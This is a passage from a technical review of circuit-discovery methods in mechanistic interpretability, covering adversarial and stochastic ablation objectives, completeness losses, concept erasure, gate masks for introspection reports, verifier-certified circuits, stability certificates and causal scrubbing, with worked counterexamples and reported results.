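The IMDB mask removes only 20% of the eligible weights, so it does little to narrow down where robustness comes from. Zheng and colleagues argue that some pretrained weights make the model less robust and add nothing to accuracy. To test whether the mask's structure matters, they restored the full network but gave the removed weights random starting values. On IMDB, accuracy under attack dropped to 13.4%. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, the full network reached 27.5% after longer fine-tuning, slightly more than the subnetwork's 26.7%.

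The mask therefore identifies pretrained weights that make a good starting point for robust fine-tuning. It doesn't show how the original BERT classifies text, because the remaining weights changed after pruning.

### A complement trained to fail

The completeness loss that Yu and colleagues use in their method, DiscoGP, is aimed at redundant circuits, which adversarial ablation can miss. During training, they also run the network with the reversed mask, 1 − m, which keeps only the complement. For a task with K possible answers, the loss is

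L_complete = −Σᵢ Σₖ (1/K) log p(yₖ | xᵢ; 1 − m).

This is smallest when the complement gives each answer a probability of 1/K. For IOI, that means even odds between the two names. The full objective is

L = L_faith + λ_c L_complete + λ_s L_sparse,

where L_faith is low when the circuit gives a high probability to the intact network's answer. The optimizer minimizes all three terms by adjusting one mask, so there is no adversary.

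In a network with two identical circuits, a mask that keeps only one of them now incurs a penalty, because the complement still answers correctly. Adding part of the second circuit to the mask can be enough to remove this penalty. If that circuit is a chain of three heads, moving any one of them into the mask breaks the chain, and the sparsity penalty favours moving only one. The other two heads stay in the complement even though the intact network uses them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two IOI circuits in GPT-2 that have more than 1,100 edges each but share only 96, and whose complements both score about 46%. A complement can therefore fail while containing most of another working circuit.

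On IOI, Yu and colleagues' joint mask over weights and edges kept about 2% of each. The circuit scored 100% and its complement scored 49.2%, about chance. ACDC has no completeness loss, yet the complement of the circuit it found also scored about chance, at 50.6%. That circuit scored only 51.6% under zero ablation, so neither part could do the task. A failing complement is therefore weak evidence by itself, because removing a few heavily used edges may disable the network whatever their role in the task.

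In the grammatical agreement task, the model chooses between two words, such as "himself" and "herself", so guessing would score about 50%. With a mask over edges only, the circuit scored 95.5% and the complement 21%. The complement usually picks the wrong word, so it must still carry information about which word is right, unless one answer is much more common in the test set. The loss is meant to bring it to even odds, not wrong answers, so the complement's low accuracy here doesn't mean that the mask has captured all the relevant information.

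A successful DiscoGP mask shows that the network cannot do the task when all the selected components are zero-ablated together. It doesn't show that each component is necessary or that the set contains everything the network uses.

### Misleading activations from a corrupted input

Haider and colleagues describe their node-pruning method as adversarial because the complement receives activations from a corrupted prompt. Their loss is

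L = (1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ Σᵢ P(mᵢ > 0).

L_faith is the KL divergence from the intact network's predictions, and the last term is the expected number of components kept. The task loss is

L_task = max(0, margin − (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)),

which is zero once the right answer leads by the chosen margin. The optimizer minimizes all of these terms, and nothing is maximized.

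The whole complement receives corrupted activations at once, so two omitted heads with opposite effects can still cancel out. An adversary would have to search for the most damaging prompt, or for the part of the complement where corrupted activations do the most harm.

Corrupted activations can still make a demanding test, because they may support a wrong answer as well as remove support for the right one. One of Haider and colleagues' tasks uses prompts such as "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", which should continue with a number above 50. The corrupted version changes the starting year to 1901, so numbers below 50 become acceptable. To answer correctly, the circuit has to carry the starting year, 1950, while the complement carries activations from the 1901 prompt. But both prompts describe a war and call for a year in the same century, so the circuit can leave out components that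 detect this shared format.

In GPT-2, the circuit for this task kept 9 of 144 attention heads and 6 of 12 MLP blocks. It answered 99.2% of test prompts correctly, with a KL divergence of 0.048. On IOI, the circuit's average logit difference was 5.0, compared with the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for intact GPT-2 small on other prompts. If the different prompts don't fully explain the gap, the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole network does. It may have left out heads that normally lower that name's score.

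Such a circuit contains components whose activations can change the answer from one that fits the corrupted prompt to one that fits the real prompt. It explains why the network's answers to those two prompts differ, which may be only part of how the network does the task.

### Two masks with opposite goals

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, trained one mask to produce a behaviour and another to suppress it. They were studying whether language models can report changes to their own activations. Each prompt lists ten labelled tokens. In some runs, they inject a vector representing a concept into the activations at one of these tokens, leaving the text unchanged. The model has to give that token's label, or answer "none" if nothing was injected.

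Each mask selects exactly 32 attention heads from a range of middle layers. The intervention replaces these heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs from another run on the same prompt:

- The gate-on mask starts from a clean run, without an injection, and inserts outputs from an injected run. Its goal is to make the model name a position.
- The gate-off mask starts from an injected run and inserts outputs from a clean run. Its goal is to make the model answer "none".

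Both losses depend on how strongly the model prefers naming a position to answering "none":

d = τ log( (1/10) Σⱼ exp(oⱼ/τ) ) − o_none.

Here oⱼ is the model's raw score for position label j, o_none is its score for "none", and τ is 0.1. With such a small τ, the first term is close to the highest of the ten position scores. The losses are

L_on = −average of log σ(d)

L_off = −average of log(1 − σ(d)).

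Minimizing the first objective raises d, and minimizing the second lowers it. Zou and colleagues trained the masks separately, so neither mask adapts to the other, whereas in VPD the adversary and the decomposition adapt to each other.

Training masks in both directions can reveal heads that one direction would miss. Suppose a model names a position whenever either of two heads detects an injection. Activating one head is enough to produce a report, so a gate-on mask can omit the other. A gate-off mask must include both, because either head alone would still produce the report. If the model names a position only when both heads detect the injection, the gate-on mask must include both and the gate-off mask needs only one.

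Zou and colleagues trained the masks on 100 concepts and 30 groups of tokens, then tested them on 100 other concepts and 30 groups with no tokens in common. Training used only the labels 0 to 9 in order. The tests added letters, number words and shuffled labels. These are the average results over all six label formats:

| Model | "None" answers in injected runs | With gate-off intervention | Positions named in clean runs | With gate-on intervention |
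|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

The gate-off intervention brought the rate of "none" answers to within 8 percentage points of the rate in clean runs for all three models. The gate-on intervention was less complete. With it, Qwen3-4B, for example, named a position in 41.8% of cases, compared with 62.3% in ordinary injected runs. Both interventions shifted answers in the intended direction for every model and label format.

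However, all the concepts came from a pool of 300 per model, chosen because the model located them most accurately in earlier trials. The results may not hold for concepts that models rarely detect.

Zou and colleagues also compared the masks with random sets of heads from the same layers, using separate validation data. At 32 heads, the trained masks had a larger effect than the random sets in both directions and all three models. This makes it unlikely that replacing an arbitrary set of 32 heads from those layers would work as well.

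The two masks share 18 heads in Qwen3-4B, 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18 in Gemma-3-12B. Two random sets of 32 heads from the searched layers would share about 5, 8 and 8. The overlap suggests that many of the same heads help to turn reports on and off, but about half of the heads in each mask are absent from the other. Because the size of each mask was fixed at 32, we cannot infer from it how many heads the mechanism contains.

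Zou and colleagues also tested whether these gate heads control which position the model names. They had found one or two "router" heads in a later layer of each model that help select the position. In a clean run, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those recorded after an injection at one token, and the router heads' outputs with those recorded after an injection at another. The models named the injection position from the router heads' recording in 38% to 40% of trials, and the one from the gate heads' recording in only 3% to 5%.

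Gate masks identify heads that can change whether a model reports an injection while most of the network runs normally. They don't isolate a circuit that could produce the report on its own, because every other head and all the MLP blocks still run.

### A classifier against a projection

Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE) does involve an adversary, but it searches for directions in a network's activations instead of selecting components. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, developed it to remove information about a concept, such as gender, from the vectors that represent words or texts. A linear classifier tries to predict the concept y from a vector x, while a projection P tries to prevent this by removing k directions from x:

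min over θ of max over P of Σₙ ℓ( yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀPxₙ) ).

Here θ contains the classifier's weights, and g⁻¹ turns its score into a prediction. The classifier minimizes the prediction error and the projection maximizes it. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest k that maximizes the error, to preserve as much other information as possible.

A projection either keeps a direction or removes it, so searching over projections is difficult for the same reason as searching over on-off masks. R-LACE therefore allows partial removal during training by letting the eigenvalues of P lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It alternates between gradient steps on the classifier and on P, and returns P to the permitted set after each step on P.

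An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a classifier, removes the direction it used and repeats the process. This can remove more directions than necessary. Suppose a representation has two coordinates,

x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n,

where n is random noise unrelated to y and has the same variance. The best linear predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. If INLP removes that direction, the remaining direction, x₁ + x₂ = y + 2n, still contains information about y, so INLP has to remove it as well. Removing x₁ would have been enough, because x₂ contains only noise. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, the best direction to remove is the covariance between the representation and the concept, which in this example points along x₁.

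In their experiments, projecting out one direction was enough to remove gender information from GloVe word vectors. It wasn't enough in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms by Obstructing Classifiers*, where Anand and Xu used R-LACE while training a model on images of coloured digits. They assigned five dimensions to colour and removed one direction from them to erase information about the digit. A classifier could still identify the digit from the colour dimensions 39% of the time, compared with about 10% by guessing.

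*LEACE* (2023) gives a closed-form solution for linear erasure, so no adversary is needed. The solution finds the nearest representation that has zero covariance with the concept.

R-LACE's objective contains no term for the network's own output, so it finds directions from which a linear classifier can read a concept, whether or not the network uses them. To test whether the network uses a direction, a researcher has to remove it and run the remaining layers. Ravfogel and colleagues report that erasing gender information reduced bias in deep nonlinear classifiers. This suggests that those classifiers had used that information, but the evidence comes from an evaluation separate from the erasure objective.

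### Adversarial training of the model itself

Adversarial training usually means training a model on worst-case inputs to make it more robust. It changes the model's weights, and so it can change the circuits that a later search finds. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this effect by training copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens, with and without an adversary. The adversarial loss was

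L = (1 − α)L_clean + αL_adv.

Both terms measure errors in next-token prediction. For L_adv, an adversary first takes ten gradient steps to find small changes to the token embeddings that increase the error. Training then adjusts all the model's weights to reduce the combined loss.

On IOI, the main adversarially trained model scored 99.4% and the standard model 99.6%, so differences in accuracy can hardly explain differences between their circuits. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 edges of each model by a gradient-based estimate of their importance, without training a mask. The edges outside each circuit received activations from a prompt with the names swapped. The table shows the first circuit size tested that reached each faithfulness score:

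| Faithfulness score | Edges in standard model | Edges in adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Adversarial training therefore led to much smaller circuits at high faithfulness scores, but not at lower ones. The five other adversarially trained models also needed fewer edges than the standard model at 90% and 95% faithfulness, as did a model trained on a different collection of text. The exact sizes are less certain, because Elimadi tested only selected circuit sizes and a different ranking of edges might give smaller circuits.

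These circuits belong to different models, so the smaller one isn't a better explanation of the original GPT-2 small. Adversarial training can also weaken the behaviour under study. On a task that requires choosing a year later than the one in the prompt, the main adversarially trained model scored 0.44 and the standard model 0.67. The adversarially trained model's circuit for that task also needed fewer edges to reach a faithfulness score of 95%, 2,000 compared with 8,000, but this difference may partly reflect the weaker behaviour.

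## What proofs and counterexamples show

The objectives described so far can select different components even in a network with only two, where simple arithmetic is enough to determine what each component does. Such examples prove that an objective can select the wrong components, but they do not show how often this happens in trained models. A proof can rule out a failure in every case that meets its stated conditions.

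### Two components that cancel

Suppose a network's output is

y = 1 + 2a − 2b,

where a and b are the fractions that remain of two components, A and B. The intact network has a = b = 1 and outputs 1. Removing both components also gives 1. Removing only B gives 3, and removing only A gives −1, so the squared error is 4 in both cases.

Under stochastic ablation, a and b vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The mean squared error is then 4 × 1/6, or about 0.67. The table gives the squared error for each possible circuit:

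| Circuit | Whole complement ablated | Random ablation (mean) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |
| A or B alone | 4 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Both components | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each component in the circuit also incurs a penalty λ, an objective that ablates the whole complement selects neither component of the pair, however small λ is, because including them doesn't reduce the error. Stochastic training, which ablates components at random, selects both if λ is below 1/3 and neither if it is higher. Adversarial training selects both until λ reaches 2, a threshold six times as high. With λ = 1, for example, stochastic training discards the pair and adversarial training keeps it.

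Whether A and B should count as important, as they do in VPD, depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict this output can ignore both components, but anyone who plans to edit A, or to study inputs on which B is inactive, needs to know about both.

Cancelling components can also mislead a search that removes one component at a time. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct a network that computes

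f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x,

where ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0. For inputs between 0 and 1, the last term alone gives the right output. But removing any single term changes the output, so the search stops at once and returns the whole network. The example extends to any number of cancelling pairs. Such a search keeps every pair, while a mask trained with the whole complement ablated has no reason to keep any of them.

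### A lookup table that passes the usual test

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme counterexample. For every data point x, they construct a component θₓ that produces the network's output on x when all other components are off. Its causal importance is 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One last component makes all the components sum to the original weights. The decomposition reproduces every output in the dataset, but it is only a lookup table. Anyone could build it without looking inside the network, and it has no entry for a new input.

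A small case shows how the table passes the usual test. Let the network compute y = x₁ + x₂, so its weights are (1, 1). The dataset contains two inputs, P = (1, 2) and Q = (2, 1), and the output is 3 for both. A possible lookup table is

θ_P = (3, 0), θ_Q = (0, 3), remainder = (−2, −2).

The network correctly outputs 3 for P with only θ_P on, and it also outputs 3 for Q with only θ_Q on. But neither component resembles the network's rule, which is to add the two numbers.

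The stricter condition requires the output for P to stay at 3 however θ_Q and the remainder are set, since both have an importance of 0 on P. Switching θ_Q back on changes the weights to (3, 3) and the output to 9. Switching on the remainder instead changes the output to −3, so the condition rejects this table. The adversary must be able to set the two separately, because switching both on halfway gives weights of (2, 0.5) and leaves the output at 3.

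In this linear example, each component must output 0 on every input except its own to pass the stricter condition exactly. For P and Q alone, θ_P = (−1, 2) and θ_Q = (2, −1) do this with no remainder. Adding a third input, such as (1, 1), makes it impossible. The third component would have to output 2 on its own input and 0 on both P and Q, but only the vector (0, 0) outputs 0 on both.

In general, a linear map on vectors with d entries can have at most d components of this kind, though tolerating small errors relaxes this limit. The condition therefore excludes lookup tables only when the dataset is large enough. For a language model, the dataset is easily large enough. VPD's main training loop covers about 13 billion token positions, while the model's widest layers have 3,072 dimensions.

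A subtler version of the problem is a decomposition that divides one general mechanism into many specialised components. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for this by comparing decompositions of different sizes. They did the same with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate MLP blocks using features that are mostly inactive. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57.0% of the features had more than one close match in a version eight times as large. For VPD, with the same eightfold difference in size, the figure was 2.7%. The argument predicts this difference, but the result is weak support for it. VPD's components are also less similar across decompositions than transcoder features are, which alone would reduce the number of multiple matches.

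### When the adversary exploits noise

An adversary can also be too strong. Suppose a network contains 1,000 circuits that it isn't using on the current input, and each still adds either 0.01 or −0.01 to a score at random. Their contributions mostly cancel, so removing all of them typically changes the score by about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32. But an adversary that removes only the roughly 500 negative ones raises the score by about 5. Training would then mark circuits as important although the network hardly relies on any of them.

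The adversary loses most of this power if it has to use the same ablations on many inputs. With 128 independent inputs, each circuit's average contribution is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01/√128, or about 0.0009. The best the adversary can do for the average score is to remove the circuits whose average is negative. This gains about 0.4 standard deviations per circuit, and the average shift is

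1,000 × 0.4 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.35.

The calculation assumes that all contributions have the same size, that their signs are independent across circuits and inputs, and that they add up. It also assumes that the adversary's objective is to raise the average score. A KL divergence counts shifts in either direction, so an actual adversary could raise the score on some inputs and lower it on others. That would do somewhat more damage, but still far less than a shift of 5.

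If each circuit instead had the same sign on every input, the adversary could still reach 5 no matter how many inputs shared the same ablations. Sharing ablations therefore reduces the effect of random noise but not that of systematic flaws, which is why VPD's evaluation shares sources across a batch.

A batch of fixed size gives less protection as the number of unused circuits grows. Under the same assumptions, with N unused circuits and B inputs, the shift is √(N/(2πB)) times the typical noise. With 128 inputs, this ratio is 1.1 for 1,000 unused circuits and 3.5 for 10,000.

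Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to demand, but they suggest requiring robustness to ablations that someone might realistically perform. For example, a researcher who removes a model's knowledge of biology would choose components for their role in biology, and those components are unlikely to match the pattern of noise on an unrelated sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that unused circuits slightly affect the output, so a description without them is mostly, but not completely, faithful.

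Noise probably doesn't explain all the weaknesses of Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition. The KL divergence from the intact model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A prediction spread evenly over the model's 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The search had to use the same setting for all 128 passages of 512 tokens, which should have limited how far it could exploit independent noise. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robust decompositions are possible.

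### Interference in a trained transformer

The argument about noise assumes that trained networks contain many connections with little or no useful effect. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated its virtual weights, the direct effects of one unit on another through the residual stream. The units were tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. There were about 331 million virtual weights because each pair of units has its own.

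In one example, the model processes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in pieces, and the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They attribute these weights to the narrow residual stream, which has only 256 dimensions for 4,096 tokens and 4,096 features.

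They scored the weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when a weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that raises the score of output token j, it is

½ w² × average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where s is the activity of the weight's source and pⱼ is the probability of token j. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if other parts of the model keep pⱼ close to zero. That is the case for "utions", whose weight is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

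Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of all virtual weights, which raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats from the intact model's 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. This supports the assumption that a network contains many connections whose joint removal does little harm. However, they did not search for the most damaging subset of these weights, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an adversary could gain from them.

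The results also make it difficult to divide weights into used and unused, because effectiveness varied continuously over about ten orders of magnitude. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, although most of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. Any cut-off for what to include in the explanation is therefore partly a choice about how much accuracy to give up.

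The evidence comes from one very small model. The model's virtual weights are products of matrices, so editing a single parameter cannot remove one. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in decompositions such as VPD, because the components of these decompositions also interact through the residual stream.

### Proving that no replacement breaks a circuit

Gradient ascent can find a damaging ablation but can't prove that none exists. A neural network verifier is a program that can supply such proofs. It takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range. Hadad and colleagues use one to certify circuits.

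They define two properties, each for a range of inputs Z. In most of their experiments, Z contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε. Let f_G be the intact network, f_C the circuit, α the activations that replace those of the complement, and δ the largest error allowed. A circuit is input-robust if, with α fixed,

‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

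A circuit is patching-robust on an image x if

‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H(Z),

where H(Z) contains all the activations that the complement can have on an image in Z. Patching is another word for replacing activations. The condition amounts to resampling ablation against an adversary that can take the replacements from any image in Z.

Verifiers normally check one network, but these conditions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the two networks into one. For input robustness, the intact network and a copy of the circuit receive the same image, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the intact network receives z, the circuit receives x, and extra connections copy the complement's activations from the intact network into the circuit. The verifier then checks that the circuit's output stays within δ of f_G(x) for every z in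 Z.

A certificate of patching robustness is weaker than VPD's condition because all the replacement activations come from the same image. If two components cancel on every image, they cancel whichever image the adversary picks, so a circuit without them can still receive a certificate. Exposing them would require using activations from two different images or restoring only one of them.

The certificate also depends heavily on the size of Z. If the circuit is empty, all activations come from z, and the output is f_G(z). An empty circuit therefore passes whenever the intact network's output varies by no more than δ within Z. In a later experiment that required both properties, Hadad and colleagues got an empty circuit in one case and excluded that case from their results.

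### What counts as the smallest circuit

To find a small certified circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and remove components one at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the condition. The result may be minimal in a stronger or weaker sense. They explain the possibilities with a network whose inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. Its output is the exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕) of six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

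- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The equal components cancel, so the network always outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x₂ for all inputs when the remaining components are set to 0.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | All six components |
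| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is only locally minimal because v₂ and v₃ can be removed together. Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with v₁ to v₅, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output. The whole network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because v₆ can be removed from it and v₁ cannot.

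Even subset-minimal circuits aren't always unique. This network has five: v₁ alone, and each pair made of v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Two of them, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄}, share no components. Searches on language models also return many different circuits, so a proof that a circuit is minimal doesn't show that it is the network's only mechanism.

The smallest circuit that meets the adversarial condition for this network is v₁ to v₅. The circuit {v₁} fails because restoring any one of v₂ to v₅ changes its output, and only v₆ can be left out safely in every combination. The circuit that meets the condition is much larger than the cardinally minimal one, but it includes every component that can affect the output.

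These differences affect what a search algorithm can guarantee. Hadad and colleagues call a condition monotonic if a circuit that meets it still meets it when more components are added. They prove that if the condition is monotonic, removing components one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit. The condition that ablates the whole complement isn't monotonic, since {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. VPD's condition is monotonic, because enlarging the circuit only takes options away from the adversary.

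Hadad and colleagues prove that input and patching robustness together are monotonic under two assumptions. The replacements must come from a range of inputs at least as large as the one for the circuit, and activations from different inputs must be free to combine. The second assumption is strong, because neurons that respond to the same pixels usually can't vary independently. Where it holds, the adversary can also break up cancelling pairs.

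Finding a cardinally minimal circuit takes more work. Hadad and colleagues first look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which a faithful circuit must keep at least one. If the condition is monotonic, the smallest set containing at least one member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. They could check only blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. In tests on 50 images of handwritten digits, some circuits from the simpler search matched this bound, so no smaller circuit could have met the condition in those cases if the assumptions for monotonicity hold.

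### Certified circuits in small vision models

Hadad and colleagues tested certification on four networks. Three classify photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The ordinary search checked each circuit only on three images, with zero ablation, while the certified search also required proof that the circuit was robust around those images. The table shows how often ordinary circuits were robust, along with average circuit sizes, counted in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the others.

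| Dataset | Components in network | Ordinary circuits that were input-robust | Size, ordinary and certified | Ordinary circuits that were patching-robust | Size, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.4% | 65.1 and 65.6 |
| MNIST | 34 | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 58.0% | 20.0 and 17.0 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 38.0% | 32.6 and 34.3 |
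| TaxiNet | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 57.1% | 5.8 and 5.4 |

All the certified circuits were robust, as the method guarantees. The ordinary circuits often failed even though the images had barely changed. Mean ablation didn't solve the problem, since only 33% to 63% of its circuits were patching-robust. These percentages exclude checks the verifier couldn't finish in time, including 31% of the patching checks on CIFAR-10.

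The ordinary circuits' apparent fragility depends on how error is measured. In the MNIST results above, an input-robust circuit had to keep the correct digit's score within 2.0 of the intact network's, and only 19.2% of the ordinary circuits did so throughout the range. Hadad and colleagues also repeated both searches, requiring instead that the correct digit keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. The ordinary search then found different circuits, averaging 5.2 neurons instead of 12.6, and 73.0% of them met the new requirement throughout the range.

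For input robustness, certification mostly added components. Compared with the ordinary circuits on MNIST, the certified ones added an average of 4.1 neurons and left out 0.8. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes from 0.01 to 0.05, the certified circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and no ordinary circuit passed.

Patching robustness can be easier to achieve than faithfulness under zero ablation, because replacing activations with those from a nearly identical image is a milder change than setting them to zero. With a pixel limit of 0.005 on MNIST, the certified circuits had 11.3 neurons, compared with 19.9 for circuits found with zero ablation. But on CIFAR-10, the patching-robust circuits contained 91% of the network's filters, so they provided very little localization.

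Certification is also slow. On CIFAR-10, finding a patching-robust circuit took 90 minutes on average, compared with about a tenth of a second for the ordinary search. Exact verification is NP-hard even for piecewise-linear networks, and Hadad and colleagues describe transformers as a major challenge for current verifiers. Their certificates cover small changes to a few images, which is a much narrower scope than a behaviour such as IOI across many sentences.

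### A certificate for the choice of examples

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by certifying the search for a circuit instead of the network itself, so its method also works for larger models, including GPT-2 small. The method guarantees that the selected components stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find the circuit.

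The method deletes each example with probability p, runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It selects a component only if statistical bounds show that the algorithm would include it in more than a fraction τ of runs. The number of changes the certificate covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For image models, Anani and colleagues normally used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. If someone replaces one example, the 60% of runs that delete it are unaffected, so a component's share of the votes can fall by at most 40 percentage points. A component with 95% of the votes would keep at least 55%, which is still a majority. With larger datasets, they obtained certificates for up to 59 changes.

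On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit used 12.9% of the edges and an ordinary circuit used 30%, and both had 100% accuracy. So removing unstable components can make a circuit smaller without reducing its accuracy on the task.

For image models, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a circuit matches the network. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the intact ResNet-101 network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits don't reproduce the network's behaviour on these images. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of the class it was meant to recognise, so a circuit that always answered with that class would score 100%.

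Stability doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness either. An algorithm that ignored the examples and always returned the same arbitrary components would receive a stability certificate. The certificate rules out dependence on a few particular examples, but the circuit can still be an artefact of the underlying algorithm's ablation method.

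## Controls: nonsense tasks, random weights and changed roles

Certificates and worked examples cover small networks or narrow ranges of inputs. For a larger trained network, a researcher can run a control by applying the same search where no mechanism for the task should exist. If the search still returns a small, accurate circuit, size and accuracy are not enough to show that a circuit is real. The most direct controls concern the sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, whose circuits are unusually small and easy to read.

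### Small circuits in sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which should make its role easier to identify.

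The study uses 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, a trained mask selects a set of nodes, called a circuit, and all other nodes are held at their average over the pretraining data. Each node is a single neuron, a single coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or a single coordinate that a layer reads or writes. The aim is to find the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

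At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted the pretraining text equally well. The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

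Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits and left the rest of each network in place, which severely damaged performance. They used one circuit to predict a mistake. This circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model failed on long nested lists, as predicted. This is better evidence than a low task loss, because the mask's training did not reward predicting such failures. But they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each.

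Gao and colleagues tuned the pruning settings over 256 runs for each combination of model and task, and the results improved dramatically. This search optimizes heavily for small size and low task loss, but it doesn't reward agreement with the intact network's internal computation.

### What causal scrubbing requires

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). This method tests an explanation by replacing activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

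The researcher first writes the explanation as a graph of readable quantities and matches each quantity to a node in the network. Suppose the network receives three numbers. The explanation is that node A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, node B computes whether the second does, and node D computes whether at least one of them does. The third number and a further node, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. This explanation permits two kinds of replacement:

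- A node can take its value from any other input on which its matched quantity is the same. On the input (5, 6, 7), A can take its value from (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both.
- An irrelevant node can take its value from any input at all.

The program works backwards from the output and draws new random inputs for these replacements at each step, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the explanation is right, average performance should stay the same.

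Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Three versions of the explanation recovered between 72% and 88% of the model's performance, and the most detailed version recovered the least. Redwood also tested a common account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it. That account recovered only 35% of the performance. Several additions, such as letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

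For a circuit, the second kind of replacement would fill the omitted nodes with values from random pretraining texts. Gao and colleagues defend the weaker test, mean ablation, by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for a circuit fixed in advance, but a mask search tries many combinations of ablations and keeps the ones that help, so it can find the exceptions even if they are rare.

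The first kind of replacement is also a problem for these circuits. Gao and colleagues tested a related property by restricting each node to two values. This worked for some tasks but not others, partly because some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate.

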